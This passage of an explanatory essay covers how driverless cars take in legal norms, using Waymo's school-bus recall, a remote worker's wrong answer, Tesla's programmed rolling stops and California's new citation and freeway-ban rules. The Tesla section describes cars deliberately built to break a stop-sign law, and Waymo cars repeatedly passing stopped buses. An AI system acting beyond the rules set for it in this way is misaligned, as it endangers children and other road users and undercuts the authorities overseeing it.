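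Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the document it filed for its software recall. The cars had features to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. Sometimes a car was already waiting for a school bus when its software calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on. In the notation of defeasible logic, the conflict looks like this:

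- r5: if a school bus has stopped with its signals on, the car typically must stay where it is.
- r6: if the car is blocking a priority vehicle, it typically must move.

Both rules are sensible, and the cars had followed them without this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software sometimes applied r6 when a car was waiting for a school bus. The update had unintentionally changed how cars across the fleet treated school buses.

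The remedy in effect ranks r5 above r6, so that a car no longer moves out of the way when it should be waiting for a school bus. Waymo also made other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses. The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the faulty release broadly |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributes to it |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix |
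| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the fix in stages |
| 20 November | The Austin school district demands a halt at certain hours |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to file a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker's mistake |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA starts to examine whether the fix worked |

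The word "recall" is slightly misleading here, because no car went back to a workshop and every car had received the fix more than three weeks before Waymo submitted the report. The recall put the change on the public record and gave NHTSA something to check.

The correction took 56 days from the first known event to the last car's update, although sending the software is quick. Waymo had to notice a pattern, find the cause, write and test a fix, and then release it gradually. That caution is usually wise, since a hasty update had a fair chance of causing another problem like the one in August. But in the meantime cars kept breaking the rule that they must stop for school buses, even though the rule itself was never in doubt.

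### A request to stop in the meantime

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from its lawyers, Austin ISD counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that, while Waymo worked on the problem, it stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

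This demand is far more precise than a rebuke. It specifies the hours of the ban and how the ban could end, but not where it applies. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes a request to halt operations around schools, whereas the letter's wording could cover every Waymo car in Austin, or even in other cities.

Waymo refused to halt. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief said, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The two sides disagreed about how much harm another violation would do, or how likely one was, and both affect whether a correction is worth spreading. A halt of more than eight hours a day would also have been expensive. Waymo evidently treated the district's letter as evidence about risk, not as an order from somebody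 with authority over its cars.

NHTSA has authority over vehicle defects, but it first responded to the letter with questions. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had stopped operating during the requested hours or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall.

Waymo has since used temporary restrictions for other problems. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road that it couldn't cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the driving software as it was before "operational changes" that Waymo made the same day, so one car's encounter led to a change for the fleet within hours. But cars were still entering flooded streets in May, and the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas.

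### Did the fix work?

The district wrote in its letter that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo assured it that software updates were in place. That is about 2.3 a week, up from roughly 1.3 a week before. The increase is weak evidence that the updates failed, because the numbers are small and Waymo didn't finish updating the cars until 17 November. Some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software.

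The later violations are harder to explain that way. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. A district official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* that "another two or three violations" followed. There were two more in Austin, on 12 and 14 January, and another on 25 March, which Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports.

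The January incident that investigators have described in most detail had little to do with how the car ranked its rules. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, sets out what happened on 12 January:

1. A bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.
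2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, and was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars driven by people passed the bus.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another human driver passed the bus.
6. The remote worker, in Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the human driver behind it followed.

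The car followed the right rule until somebody told it that the rule's condition was false. Better ranking of r5 and r6 doesn't help if the software accepts that no school bus with active signals is there. The incident also shows that a robot designed to ask when it is unsure depends on the reliability of the answer. Here a wrong "No" could endanger a child, while a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed the car briefly, so it would be reasonable to require a second opinion before the car acts on a "No" that contradicts flashing lights and an extended arm.

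Waymo's fix reached every affected car, but it may not have corrected every way of breaking the rule. The recall concerns cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off too soon because two rules conflicted. NHTSA's investigation is wider. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers cars passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, is doing so or is finishing, and any car that passes while the stop arm is out. Even a complete fix for the rule conflict could leave many of these violations.

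The fault described in the recall may not explain the earliest violations, unless the cars involved received the faulty release early. Austin's videos start in August, but Waymo did not deploy the release broadly until mid-September.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. By mid-November 2026, neither NHTSA nor the Safety Board had published final findings from their investigations.

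Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but citations are a poor measure of how often cars break the rule. The first event that Waymo attributed to the defect didn't lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, so cars meet fewer stopped school buses. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which a car passes illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, which is needed to tell whether a drop in violations comes from better driving or fewer buses.

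NHTSA also asked whether the cars treat school buses differently in different places, and if so why. Many companies limit a self-driving system to an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which engineers intend it to work, such as particular streets, weather and times of day. A company can use these limits to restrict a correction to one city. There was little reason to do so for school buses, because a car that sets off too soon is dangerous everywhere. But if a state had an unusual rule about which lanes must stop, an update based on complaints from that state could make cars elsewhere stop unnecessarily.

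### What people do and what they allow machines to do

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. A robot that learned only by watching them would have concluded that drivers may pass a stopped school bus. Doing so was illegal, and the bus had cameras on its side to catch drivers who did it.

Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs without quite stopping. In October 2020, Tesla introduced a version of this habit in the test release of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which still required a human driver to supervise the car. According to Tesla's January 2022 recall report to NHTSA, a car with the feature on could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if several conditions held. Among them, the car had to detect no relevant vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per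 hour or less.

After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the feature with a software update. The reason was that a car that doesn't stop at a stop sign increases the risk of a crash, although Tesla said it knew of no collisions or injuries related to the feature.

The scope of Tesla's exception was well designed. It specified a place, a speed and a list of people who must not be present, and an engineer could have checked each condition. But nobody entitled to permit the exception had done so. The law still required all drivers to stop, even though many didn't and police often let them off.

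Tesla's cars and human drivers were subject to the same rule, but they broke it in different ways. A person who rolls through a stop sign breaks the rule once, while a company that programs the exception decides in advance that tens of thousands of cars may break it whenever certain conditions hold. Police can overlook one driver's violation without approving of it, but a regulator that knew about the programmed exception and did nothing would come close to granting permission.

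Scheutz and Little's learner takes its norms from what other agents do. On an ordinary road, it would probably learn something very like Tesla's feature, unless someone first excluded the drivers who break the rule.

Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but still decided on a recall over its own cars passing them. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards also meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

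### Police notices in California

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police have no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a California law called AB 1777 and new regulations from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) have let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an apparent traffic violation. The notice makes the manufacturer responsible, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Inside Global Tech's legal summary says the company has 72 hours to respond.

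The notice resembles a rebuke, since it concerns what one car did on one street, but it goes to the organisation that can change all the others. A person who gets a ticket can improve only one driver. What the notice can't tell the company is how far the correction should reach. Suppose an officer reports a car that turned left where a sign forbids it. The company would need to find out which of these explanations is right:

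| Cause | Where the fix belongs |
|---|---|
| The map of this junction is out of date | This junction, for every car that uses it |
| The software misreads signs of this type | Every such sign, for every car |
| This car has a dirty camera | This car |
| A remote worker gave a wrong instruction | The remote workers' training or procedures |

The car's offence calls for new driving software across the fleet only in the second case. In the others, a general change would be unnecessary and might make the cars worse. The officer can't tell which case it is, just as a nurse can't tell why a robot reached for her mug. The law avoids this problem by leaving the diagnosis to the company, but the company has a commercial interest in finding a narrow cause.

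### Orders to leave an area

The same rules give emergency officials the more direct power to keep a company's cars away from an area, during a fire for example, by drawing a virtual boundary on a map (geofencing). ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* describes this power and a requirement that companies answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Under AB 1777, a company has two minutes after receiving a geofencing order to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

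Unlike a rebuke, the order supplies nearly all of von Wright's components:

| Component | In the order |
|---|---|
| Issuer | An emergency official |
| Character | Must |
| Subject | The company, on behalf of its driverless cars |
| Content | Leave the area, or stay out of it |
| Place | Inside the boundary |
| Duration | The emergency |

Software can easily check the place, because a car's position is either inside the boundary or outside it. The car doesn't need to recognise the scene, so it can obey even if it has never encountered a burst water main. The duration is harder to check because it depends on an event, like the nurse's "during rounds", and a car on the other side of the city can't see whether a fire is out. Somebody has to announce the end or set a time in advance. Otherwise, the cars may avoid the street long after the fire engines have left.

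The order also shows the difference between whom a norm binds and which machines need to receive it. It binds the company, which has to pass it on. A car already inside the boundary needs it at once, while a car ten miles away needs it only if a passenger asks to go there. A human taxi driver may not need it at all, because a police officer at the cordon can wave the taxi away. This difference in how officials can reach them is a good reason to address the order only to driverless fleets. The reason doesn't depend on machines having less right to be near a fire.

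Such an order is better kept as a temporary rule than trained into the driving network. If the network had learned from recordings of cars turning away from that street, deleting the order would not undo what it had learned.

### A ban that spread beyond its issuer's authority

The new regulations also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Within months, a change to Waymo's permit restricted where its cars could operate. This change was not an emergency order or a response to a single police notice.

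In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones on freeways. To correct the problem, the company paused freeway rides in several cities and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. It later resumed the rides. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

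On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the agency calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban includes hundreds of miles of freeway with no roadworks, because nobody could rely on the cars to recognise where the narrower rule applied. A hospital might likewise have to keep a robot away from the desk all day if the robot can't tell when rounds are taking place.

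The DMV still allows Waymo's cars on ordinary streets. It also allows the company to test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, so the ban depends on whether a person is in control, not on the make of car.

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. Outside California, Waymo treated the DMV's order as a reason to check its own cars. That makes sense for construction zones, which are dangerous for the same reasons in Arizona as in California. But the terms of the restriction are less clear in the other states. The California ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Elsewhere, the company said only that the pause was temporary and that it was evaluating its performance (Kelety, 2026, *California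 bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).
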